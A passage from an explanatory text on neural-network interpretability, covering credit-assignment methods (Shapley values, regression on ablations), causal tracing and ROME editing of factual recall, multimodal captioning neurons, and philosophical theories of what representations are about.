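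$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big],$$

where $S_i(R)$ is the set of components that come before $i$ in order $R$. This is the only formula with four properties: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable components get equal shares, a component that never changes any group's output gets 0, and the shares for a sum of two games are the sums of the shares.

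With the missing components set to zero, the example network gives these outputs on (1, 1).

| Components left in place | Output |
|---|---|
| Any group without A | 0 |
| A alone; A and B; A and C; A, B and D | 0 |
| A and D; A, C and D | 2 |
| A, B and C; all four | 3 |

C adds 3 whenever A and B are already there, which happens in a third of the orders, so its share is 1. B adds 3 if A and C are already there, but removes D's 2 if A and D are already there. Each happens in a third of the orders, so B's share is $3/3 - 2/3 = 1/3$. D adds 2 only if it arrives after A and before B, which happens in a sixth of the orders, so D also gets 1/3. That leaves 4/3 for A.

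D gets a share although it writes nothing in the intact network, because the formula averages over damaged networks and D is useful in some of them. Without D, the other three would get 1 each. Adding D takes 2/3 from B and gives 1/3 each to A and D. This is a reasonable measure of how much the network relies on each component under damage, but it is misleading as an account of where the 3 came from on this run. B and D also get equal shares, although removing B lowers the value by 1 and removing D doesn't change it.

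Sundararajan and colleagues also worry that Shapley values depend on combinations of input values very different from any in the training data. They show that integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree on a simple function. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller input, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

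Dividing credit solves the problem of overdetermination. If either of two components is enough to produce the output and they write the same amount, both formulas give each component half the credit.

### Lesioning trained networks

An exact calculation needs the network's output for all $2^n$ groups of components, so for large networks researchers sample random orderings of the components instead. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) does this for three kinds of network.

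They first trained small networks with 200 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, some with regularisation, a penalty on large weights. After the 40 neurons with the highest Shapley values were removed, the regularised networks did no better than guessing, while the unregularised ones still got 50% right. In unregularised networks with about 50 neurons, just enough for the task, the size of a neuron's weights had almost no correlation with its Shapley value.

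The largest test was on Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer has eight alternative MLPs, called experts, and uses two of them per token. Dixit and colleagues scored all 256 experts on arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. They sampled 1,000 orders, which took just under nine days on one GPU. One expert in the second layer stood out on every task. Removing it lowered average accuracy, originally 87.8%, by 16%, while removing the other seven experts in its layer made little difference.

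They then removed experts according to their arithmetic scores and tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems of which it normally solves about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts lowered accuracy by 14%. Removing a single high-scoring expert lowered it by about as much, and removing the top 40 reduced it to zero. So the scores are also informative on a harder task. The drop to zero also suggests a weakness in the scoring method, because each sampled order passes through many models with far more than 40 experts missing, and much of the averaging may involve models that barely work.

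Approximations can reduce the computation needed. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) used one based on pairs of components to score the attention heads of TinyLlama on 500 maths problems, and found the most important heads in layers 8 to 16. However, an approximation based on pairs can miss effects that appear only in larger groups. In the example network, counting only single components and pairs, starting from an empty network, would give A and D a credit of 1 each and give B and C none, because B and C are useful only in a group of three.

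### Regression on random ablations

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, start from what the scores should predict. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), ablates many random sets of components and fits a linear formula to the results. If $S$ is the set left in place, it chooses $b$ and the scores $w_i$ to minimise

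$$\sum_{S}\Big(b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i - v(S)\Big)^2.$$

COAR doesn't require the scores to add up to the output. They only have to predict what happens when several components are missing.

The scores depend on how much one ablates. The table compares the formulas on the input (1, 1). In the last two rows, each component is ablated independently.

| Formula | A | B | C | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
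| Gradient times activation | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Integrated gradients, one component at a time | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Shapley values | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Regression, ablating 10% of the time | 2.61 | 0.81 | 2.43 | 0.18 | 6.03 |
| Regression, ablating half the time | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 2.75 |

When ablations are rare, the regression scores approach the effects of removing each component alone from the intact network. Averaged over all ablation rates from 0 to 1, the scores equal the Shapley values. At a rate of one half, the fitted formula's predictions correlate at 0.70 with the true outputs of the 16 possible groups. A sum of separate scores can't do much better here, because B's contribution depends on whether C and D are present.

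Shah and colleagues tested COAR on image classifiers, two ResNets and a vision transformer. They ablated new random sets of components and correlated the predicted outputs with the actual ones. The components were filters in the ResNets and rows of weight matrices in the vision transformer.

| Model | Components | Share ablated | Ablated runs used for fitting | COAR | Removing one at a time | Gradient times parameter |
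|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Vision transformer | 82,944 | 5% | 200,000 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

Two methods based on integrated gradients did much worse, with correlations of at most 0.11. The comparison favours COAR, which was fitted to the same kind of ablation used in the test, but its advantage is still large. It beat one-at-a-time removal on the two ResNets even with a fifth of the runs. COAR also worked on language models. With 2.5% of components ablated, the average correlation was 0.85 for GPT-2 on short stories and 0.66 for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, on yes-or-no questions.

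The scores are useful for editing. Shah and colleagues used them to pick eight of the ResNet-50's filters. Removing these cut accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% and left overall accuracy about the same. This kind of editing doesn't require knowing whether the filters detect fences, pass the information on or turn it into an answer.

### Equal scores, different jobs

Two components can receive equal credit even though they represent different things, which matters when attributing a feature. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that adds four numbers. One internal value holds the sum of the first two, and another the sum of the last two. On the input (3, 4, 5, 2), both values are 7 and the output is 14, so integrated gradients give each value a score of 7. The scores are correct, but they don't show that the two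 values stand for different sums. Geiger and colleagues stress that this is a limit of any single score, not a flaw in integrated gradients.

One proposal is to use activation patching to check whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. With (1, 1, 6, 3) as the other input, replacing the first sum changes the output to 9 and replacing the second changes it to 16, so the test can tell the two apart.

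Defenders of the formulas mostly accept the limit. Apollo Research says it wanted to measure how strongly features interact, not what the interaction computes. Dixit and colleagues write that their method shows what each unit does but not how it does it.

One reply is to give each component many scores. This works for Geiger and colleagues' example, where the components' scores would soon differ across several inputs, and an attribution profile would trace one value to the first two numbers and the other to the last two. Dixit and colleagues also calculated each filter's Shapley value for every pixel of the faces produced by an image generator, then grouped the filters by these maps. Removing one group turned brown hair blond, and removing another turned open smiles into closed ones. Shah and colleagues looked at which images gave a filter its highest scores. For some filters, these images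 all showed one kind of thing, such as watch faces, but for others they had little in common.

Such profiles add information about what a component affects, but they can still fail to show which component computes a feature. In the example network without D, A computes the AND and B copies it. In a second network, A writes $x_1 + x_2$ to $d$ and B writes $\mathrm{ReLU}(d - 1)$ to $e$, so A only adds the inputs and B computes the AND. The two networks give the same output on every input, whichever components one sets to zero, so Shapley values, regression scores and single ablations of the output are identical in both, even with a separate score for each input. Gradient times activation does differ, but it gives A a score of 6 in the second network and 3 in the original, so A scores higher in the network where it only adds the inputs.

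To separate the two networks, one has to score internal values as well as the output $e$, because on (1, 1) A and B each get half the credit for $e$ in both networks. A's contributions to the internal value $d$ differ between the networks. On the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), they are 0, 0, 0 and 1 in the original and 0, 1, 1 and 2 in the second, where they are a linear function of the inputs. But A is the only component that writes to $d$, so these contributions are just the values of $d$, and one could test them for linearity without dividing any credit.

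## Two disputed cases: recalled facts and described images

When a language model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", it supplies information that isn't in the prompt. Researchers have credited this ability to MLPs in the middle of the network, earlier MLPs, attention heads, and several layers working together. A similar dispute concerns models that describe images, where the concept of a horse could belong to the part that processes the image or the part that writes the caption. In both cases, researchers have used methods that measure different things.

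### Tracing a fact to the middle layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran the 48-layer GPT-2 XL three times on each prompt. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject (such as "The Space Needle"), which usually stops the model from answering correctly. In the third, they kept the same noise but restored one internal state to its value from the first run, then measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

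Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring just the state at layer 15 on the subject's last token brought back 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs brought back up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6.

Like ablation, restoration can't distinguish a component that computes a value from one that passes it on. In the example network, suppose the noise turns the input (1, 1) into (0, 0), and the output falls from 3 to 0. Restoring the output of A, B or C alone brings the network's output back to 3. Meng and colleagues got better evidence from a further test, in which they restored a state but held the MLPs after it at their noisy values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring states in higher layers kept most of its effect. So the MLPs in between seem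 to do something essential with the subject. Meng and colleagues proposed that these MLPs look up facts about the subject, which attention later copies to the last token. They also proposed that any of these middle layers could hold any fact.

To test this, they edited the weights with a method called ROME (rank-one model editing). It treats the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP as a memory that maps keys to values. The key $k_*$ is the average pattern of neuron activity at the subject's last token. The value $v_*$ is an output vector chosen so that the model gives a new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle. The edited matrix is

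$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*},$$

where $C$ describes how keys vary over ordinary text and helps to keep the change small for other subjects. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$.

Meng and colleagues made 7,500 such edits to GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The new answer became more likely than the old one in almost every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the right answer was still more likely than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing and 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning of one layer. Edits generalised best around layer 18, close to where tracing had found the strongest effects.

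At the time, this was good evidence that the middle layers store facts. But ROME optimizes $v_*$ for its effect on the answer, so a successful edit shows that later components use what the layer writes there, not that the layer held the original fact.

### Early MLPs and attention heads

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how information reaches the last position, using about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They stopped the last position from attending to the subject in a window of neighbouring layers. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. In "Beats Music is owned by", information about ownership therefore seems to reach the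 last position before information about Beats Music does.

They then applied the logit lens to the subject's last token and measured what share of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose to nearly 50% in later layers. For "Iron Man", the list included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "armor". Setting ten consecutive early MLPs to zero at that token cut the share at layer 40 by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%. This experiment is relevant to origin because it measures what the subject's vector contains, not the final answer. However, zeroing an early MLP would have the same effect whether the MLP looked up facts about the subject or only helped to recognise its name.

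The last step was to find which components put the answer into the last position. In 68.2% of prompts, the model's answer was the top token in at least one layer's attention output, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. This is a form of direct logit attribution, so it is evidence about functional role. The attention heads also select one attribute from many. The answers that attention produced ranked only about 1,000th on average in the logit-lens list for the subject.

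For 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights link the subject's tokens directly to the answer. They concluded that attention heads also store facts. They agree with Meng and colleagues about the subject's last token and about attention carrying information from it, but in their account much of the lookup happens earlier and the heads do more than copy.

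### Why tracing doesn't say where to edit

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether editing a fact works best at the layer where tracing locates it, as it should if tracing shows where the model stores the fact. For each layer and each of 652 facts known to GPT-J, the paper compared the tracing effect with the success of a ROME edit, measured as the share of the possible rise in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

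These figures overstate the case. ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance presumably came from that layer, leaving little else for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left plenty for tracing to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. The clearest relationship appeared when they fine-tuned the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject, which is almost the same task as tracing.

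Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Tracing is used to find which states carry the information, whereas editing tests where a change would have the desired effect, so their result doesn't show where a fact originates or is used in the unedited model. It also doesn't contradict tracing's finding about the subject's last token, since ROME works better there than at other tokens.

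Later results vary by model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares tracing with editing in two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, tracing results correlated with editing success at 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. The high correlation is compatible with Hase and colleagues' findings, because a method can find the best layers on average without predicting the best layer for a particular fact. In Llama 3.1 and 3.2, according to *ZeroUnlearn* (2026), tracing effects at the subject's last token peak in the bottom layers, but editing there damages the models' general abilities.

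The layer that tracing identifies also depends on the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing located the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris at layer 16 for "is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a third phrasing. Unless the model stores the fact in all three layers, tracing is too imprecise to pick out a single layer.

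### Many layers and more than one path

The original experiments used GPT models, and some newer models seem to differ. Choe, Cho and colleagues repeated the experiments on 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025). In the GPT models and most Llama models, early MLPs mattered most. In Qwen models, early attention also had large tracing effects, and zeroing its output at the subject's last token substantially reduced the number of related words the model produced. Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models keep many facts in early attention.

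Another of their tests supports the opposite conclusion. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, they restored a state and then held one module at its noisy values in the layers where effects were most concentrated. Holding attention reduced the effect of restoration by only 8%, while holding the MLP reduced it by 84%. They attribute the 8% figure to information bypassing the blocked attention. But early attention also joins the parts of a name, and a model that can't combine "Space" and "Needle" can't look up facts about the Space Needle, wherever those facts are stored. This explanation fits the results at least as well. Either module could in principle select the right fact, since *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs one network that does so with an MLP and another that does so with attention heads alone.

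The most detailed recent study, *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026), finds that no single layer is enough to retrieve a fact. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They first copied Merkel's state at one layer into all later layers, so that those layers could no longer change it. On average, the answer stayed correct once the copied state came from about layer 5 in Llama or layer 8 in Qwen. Next, they looked for a set of layers in which each one was necessary. They passed Merkel's state through only the chosen layers and gave the layers in between the states from the same sentence about Bill Gates.

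These paths averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the embedding as a step. A third of the paths in Llama and 79% of those in Qwen skipped at least one layer. When the search could also use deeper layers, it found a different working path for over 80% of facts in both models. These second paths were longer and ended around layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen.

Hochman and colleagues think this explains the mismatch between tracing and editing, because an edit can succeed by changing any necessary step, even one that doesn't supply the fact. They don't know whether the models use the deeper paths in ordinary runs, so these paths may be like component D, which works only after an intervention. Each of their steps is a whole layer, with attention and an MLP, and a necessary layer may only convert a value into a form that the next layer can use. The study is still good evidence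 against a single origin for each fact.

A study of how components are used can locate the same kind of task in a much smaller part of the network. *Beyond Patching* attributes factual recall in Pythia-160M to one attention head, which it classes as a reader. The lookup could still be spread over many layers if this one head delivers the result.

### Stored facts and active features

The test for computing gives an awkward result for recalled facts. Suppose a model represents every company by its own direction, orthogonal to the others. "Owned by Apple" is then a linear function of the residual stream, the sum of the coordinates for Apple's companies. An attention head that turns "Beats Music" into "Apple" would therefore count as copying, even though only the head's weights contain the list of Apple's companies. The test can show where a feature becomes easy to read, but it may miss a purely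 linear component that supplies the knowledge the feature depends on.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes dispositional beliefs from occurrent judgments. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, but isn't actively judging it to be so. In a neural network, the weights would encode dispositional beliefs and the activations would encode occurrent judgments. A feature is active on a particular input, so a rule for attributing features doesn't automatically identify which weights hold a fact.

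In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four language models on invented facts about films and actors. They then ran each original model with the fine-tuned weights swapped in only at certain tokens or components. Unlike patching an activation, swapping weights preserves what earlier components wrote, so it can help show whether a component retrieves a fact or passes it on.

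Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token restored nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, while using them everywhere else restored almost none. For some models and sentences, one of the two positions was enough. A model can therefore learn the same fact in two ways, by adding it when it reads the name or by retrieving it just before the answer. Retrieval relied on attention that had learned the type of task and on MLPs in the final layers that had learned the particular facts. These results are the best evidence here about origin in the weights, though models may store facts from a short fine-tuning differently from facts learned in pretraining.

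Nobody knows in advance where a model will store facts it learns in ordinary training. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that checking one localisation method against another only measures whether they agree. It instead provides a testbed that fixes which weights will hold specific knowledge before the model is trained on the data.

The choice of location matters in practice when someone wants a model to forget a fact. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of choosing which weights to fine-tune in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They selected components either by their effect on the output, using causal tracing or attribution patching, or by their role, choosing the MLPs that look up the fact. For the sports played by 1,567 athletes, they identified these MLPs by finding the layers where a classifier's accuracy at predicting the sport rose sharply.

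Editing the lookup MLPs made the old answers harder to recover with multiple-choice questions, and retraining on half of the edited facts brought back less of the other half. Editing components chosen by their effect on the output often worked no better than fine-tuning the whole model. Guo and colleagues found that those edits mostly changed the parts that extract a fact, so any other component that could read the fact still had access to it.

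For recalled facts, the rules give these answers.

| Rule | What it credits | Practical question |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Several early and middle layers at the subject's last token, mainly their MLPs, and sometimes late MLPs at the last position | Where should one remove a fact so that other prompts can't retrieve it? |
| Immediate readers | Later layers at the subject's token and the heads that attend to it | Which components could still pass the fact on? |
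| Direct effect on the output | Mostly upper attention heads, and some MLPs, at the last position | Where can one block or monitor this answer? |
| Removing one component | Only components without a good backup | Can the model do without this component? |
| Shapley values | Probably both the usual path and its backups | How much does recall rely on each component under damage? |

Tracing isn't in the table because it identifies every state that carries enough information to restore the answer, regardless of which component supplied that information. It is most useful for choosing which token to intervene at.

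### Turning an image into words

In the second case, the possible origins are separate networks. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) studies a captioning model with three parts. BEIT, an image encoder trained without any text, turns a picture into 196 vectors, one for each patch. A linear layer, the *adapter*, maps these vectors into GPT-J's word-embedding space, and is the only part trained on pictures paired with text. GPT-J then writes the caption with the same weights it had before it received any images.

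They first tested whether the adapter translates images into words. For 1,000 images, they found the five tokens closest to each of the adapter's output vectors. They then used a model trained on images and text to score how well these tokens matched the picture. The tokens scored 19.17, no better than those for random vectors (19.22). Nouns from people's descriptions of the same pictures scored 27.89.

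They then looked for the neurons inside GPT-J that do the translating. They scored each neuron by multiplying its value before the nonlinear step by the gradient of the logit for the caption's first noun with respect to that value. For the 100 highest-scoring neurons per image, they applied the logit lens to the vector that the neuron writes. About half of these neurons gave lists of readable words. These lists scored 23.43 for how well they matched the picture, almost as high as GPT-J's full captions (23.62), while lists paired with the wrong pictures scored 21.74. Most of the top neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of 28. One neuron in layer 14 responds to horses and promotes words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies".

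Two more tests supported this account. In all 12 categories tested, the patches that activated the neurons matched the outlines of objects better than the patches that activated random neurons from the same layers. Removing the 6,400 top-scoring neurons, about 1.4% of the total, lowered the noun's probability by 80% on average, while removing the same number of random neurons hardly changed it. The second test is rather easy to pass, because the score selects neurons for their estimated effect on that noun.

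Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that the translation happens inside GPT-J, which seems right for words. But the adapter's vectors could represent a horse without lying near the embedding of "horse" or any other token. Because the adapter is linear, any linear function of its output is also a linear function of BEIT's output. By the linear test, the adapter can therefore copy or lose a feature but can't compute one. None of these experiments tests whether a linear function of BEIT's output can already identify horses.

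The label "horse" can refer to two features. One represents a horse in the picture, and the other makes the word "horse" more likely. The first could come from BEIT, while the second originates in GPT-J. The adapter learned to connect them by mapping pictures of horses to inputs that GPT-J's existing neurons respond to, but it computes neither feature.

Newer work shows that attention heads, as well as neurons, affect such concepts. In *Head pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) ranked attention heads in language and vision-language models by how relevant their outputs are to a concept when read through the model's final decoding layer. Editing as few as 1% of the heads could suppress or strengthen a concept, including in image captions. This is evidence about the heads' functional role, but it doesn't show where they get the concept.

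*Where Identity Lives* (2026) examines where multimodal models store knowledge of people's identities. It combines causal tracing with tests that transplant weights, because a layer can be involved in recognising someone without being a good place to edit. Both methods pointed to certain MLP layers, and targeting these layers was important for making a model forget selected people without also training it on examples it should remember. As with the athletes' sports, tests on the weights seem more useful than tracing alone for removing knowledge.

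When the captioning model's captions miss an object, attribution by origin shows an engineer what to improve. If BEIT's output doesn't distinguish horses from cows at all, no adapter can restore the difference. If it does, but the captions still confuse them, the fault is in the adapter or GPT-J. GPT-J's first layers are the first to use the adapter's output, so they matter to someone who wants to attach a different image encoder, since a new adapter has to produce vectors that those layers can use. Measuring direct effects on the output identifies the neurons and heads that promote the noun, which are the components to change if a word should not appear in captions. Removing BEIT or the adapter would remove all of GPT-J's information about the picture, so ablation can't separate their contributions unless one removes smaller parts, such as the single direction that represents a horse.

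## Theories of what a representation is about: causes, uses and selection

In a model that captions pictures, a feature labeled "horse" might be one that pictures of horses activate, or one that makes the model more likely to output the word "horse". Philosophers have long debated a similar question about animals, usually with the example of a frog. Cells in the frog's visual system fire when something small and dark moves past, and the frog shoots out its tongue, usually catching a fly. The firing might represent a fly, food, or a small dark moving thing. When the frog snaps at a plastic pellet, it has made a mistake if the firing represents food, but it has seen correctly if the firing represents a small dark moving thing.

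This dispute is about content. Which component a feature belongs to is a different question, although causes and uses compete in both.

### Causes and the disjunction problem

On the simplest theory, a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* calls this the crude causal theory. The theory rules out misrepresentation. Suppose someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. Because the paper caused their "cat" state, the theory implies that the state represents cats or crumpled paper, so the person was right. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

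Interpretability researchers have the same problem. Chalmers notes that a well-known feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of Anthropic's models also responds to other bridges. It could be a Golden Gate feature that is sometimes wrong, or an accurate feature for a wider group of bridges. Researchers can't tell which it is from a list of the inputs that activate it.

Fred Dretske tried to do better with a strict notion of information. A state $R$ indicates a condition $C$ if, given normal background conditions,

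$$P(C \mid R) = 1.$$

A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, as long as only people ring doorbells. If squirrels start ringing them too, a ring no longer indicates this. But a state that indicates $C$ can't occur without $C$, so it can't be wrong, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out. Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. Selection or learning gives the state that function, which it can fail to perform, so it can be wrong.

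Dretske himself found a difficulty with this. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which leads them down to sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their death. In that case, the magnets misrepresent the oxygen level if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but represent the field correctly if their function is to indicate the local magnetic field. Both descriptions fit the history equally well, because the magnets indicated low oxygen by indicating the field.

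Dretske's solution was to require that the animal can learn new ways of detecting the same thing, so that no fixed list of nearby causes could be the content. This requirement would rule out error in innate perception, which seems unacceptable, and Dretske later dropped it as a condition for having content.

In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga distinguishes two kinds of remaining uncertainty. *Horizontal* indeterminacy concerns which link in the causal chain a state represents, such as the fly, the light it reflects or the pattern on the retina. *Vertical* indeterminacy concerns which property of a single link it represents, such as being a fly, being food or being small and dark.

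### What the consumer needs

Ruth Millikan's theory starts from the *consumer*, the system that uses the state. In the frog, this is the system that catches prey. On her theory, the content is whatever had to be true for this system's past uses of the signal to help frogs survive. There had to be food where the frog snapped, so the content is "frog food". The same reasoning applies to signals between animals. When a beaver splashes its tail, others dive for cover. This helps them only if there is danger, so the splash means danger.

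On this theory, a signal can be unreliable as long as it was right often enough for the consumer to have benefited. Artiga also credits the theory with solving the horizontal problem, because the fly, not the light pattern, feeds the frog. One could object that the frog also needs light from the fly to reach its eye before it can catch the fly. Artiga replies that one should take the signal as given and ask what else the consumer needed, which excludes conditions that matter only because they produce the signal.

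The vertical problem is harder. A useful fly had to be nutritious, small enough to swallow and free of poison. Critics add that it also had to be uninfected and that no crow could be standing nearby. The content becomes absurdly specific if it includes everything the consumer needed.

Paul Pietroski raises a different objection with his story of the kimu, animals that are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see something red. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state means something like "fewer snorf this way", although a kimu might never have seen a snorf and would walk up to a red flag surrounded by snorf. Millikan accepts this result, but it seems a poor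 description of what the kimu see, even if it correctly explains why they still have the state.

### What the producer responds to

Karen Neander defends the producer's side. On her theory, as Collier explains in *Seeing Past Causes*, a non-conceptual state represents $F$ exactly when its function is to be caused by $F$. So the kimu's state represents red, and the frog's represents something small, dark and moving, because a fly's food value has no effect on the frog's eye. Her theory still depends on selection, since frogs have these cells because responding to small dark things got their ancestors fed, but the content is what the cells respond to, not the benefit that followed.

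Neander argues from the science of perception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mainstream theories of vision hold that a visual system represents visible surfaces first and hidden properties only afterwards. The consumer theory, by contrast, can imply that the frog's visual system represents only the hidden property. Millikan replies that animals do seem to represent things like food, which no sense organ can detect directly. Neander's rule, as stated, also brings back the horizontal problem, because the pattern on the retina causes the cells to fire too.

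Nicholas Shea's theory draws on both approaches. To represent something, a state must carry information about it, and later parts of the system must use that information in a way that explains their success. This rules out information that nothing uses, but it may still leave more than one candidate for what the frog's state represents, since "fly" and "small dark thing" both help to explain how the frog gets fed.

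Shea also allows functions to come from learning as well as evolution, which matters for neural networks such as language models, because they are trained but have no evolutionary history. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain this with Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person that lightning creates by accident in a swamp. If content requires an evolutionary history, Swampman's thoughts are about nothing. Shea accepts that they are about nothing at first, but holds that Swampman's states acquire content as he interacts with the world and learns from feedback.

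### The theories behind interpretability methods

Chalmers sorts most theories of content by two kinds of principle. *Information* principles tie a state's content to what the state correlates with upstream, and *use* principles tie it to the state's downstream effects. Interpretability methods rely on them to different degrees. A probe (a classifier trained to predict something from activations) relies on information. In a network trained on the board game Othello, for example, a probe can predict whether there is a black tile on square e4. Correlations like this are easy to find, so researchers also changed the activations to those for a white tile. The network's moves changed accordingly, which adds evidence about use.

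By contrast, Chalmers argues that causal tracing relies "almost wholly on use". An activation counts as representing that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris because restoring it brings back the answer "Paris". He seems right about what tracing measures. The restored state comes from a run with the correct subject, so the experiment shows that the state depends somewhat on the prompt, but it doesn't test which other prompts would produce the same state.

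Sparse autoencoders usually provide some evidence of both causes and uses, since researchers label a feature by the texts that activate it and then steer with it. Even so, Chalmers warns that a feature may not represent the concept it is labeled with. A "sycophancy" feature that is active whenever a model flatters someone could reflect a disposition to flatter, even if the model has no concept of flattery.

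Chalmers thinks neither principles based on information nor principles based on use are enough alone to determine what a representation is about. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use often leaves several candidates.

In 2023, Jacqueline Harding proposed conditions that combine the two and that researchers can test. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, restate them. For a state $R$ to represent a property $P$ in a task:

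1. $R$ bears information about $P$.
2. The system uses that information to perform the task.
3. $R$ could misrepresent $P$.

They illustrate this with a circuit that compares two pairs of inputs. $B_1$ is 1 if the first two inputs match, $B_2$ is 1 if the last two match, and the output $C$ is 1 if $B_1$ equals $B_2$. Suppose the last two inputs stand for the expressions on two faces. $B_2$ then carries information about whether the expressions match, and $C$ uses it. If both faces are smiling and someone sets $B_2$ to 0, the circuit treats the expressions as different and gives a wrong answer, so $B_2$ can misrepresent.

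The conditions have practical consequences. Williams and colleagues describe Harding's argument that iterative null space projection, a popular method of removing information, can't distinguish the content a researcher has in mind from other content that tends to occur with it.

Philosophers disagree about whether the third condition belongs on the list. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation don't explain success and failure by themselves. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats it as redundant for its own purposes. Chalmers regards it as a test that a theory of content should pass, rather than as something that determines content. The condition is still useful in experiments, because causing a specific, predicted error is better evidence than a correlation.

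However, the conditions don't solve the disjunction problem, because more than one proposed content can meet them. The bridge feature probably carries information about both the Golden Gate Bridge and bridges in general, and the model may well use both. Setting $B_2$ to the wrong value shows that an experimenter can make it wrong, but not which of a trained network's own responses are errors.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) finds three notions of representation across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. On the first, any state that carries information is a representation, and misrepresentation is impossible. On the second, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could use. On the third, the state must actually affect later processing or behaviour. When someone sees a face in an electrical outlet, for example,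 the relevant brain area has made an error on the second notion if its task is to find people. On the first notion, it may simply represent "face or outlet".

Baker and colleagues don't rank the three, because they suit different research questions. They also warn that evidence of how a representation is used doesn't necessarily show what it represents. Researchers have known for decades that the optic tectum in the frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and controls the frog's snapping, but they still disagree about what its activity represents.

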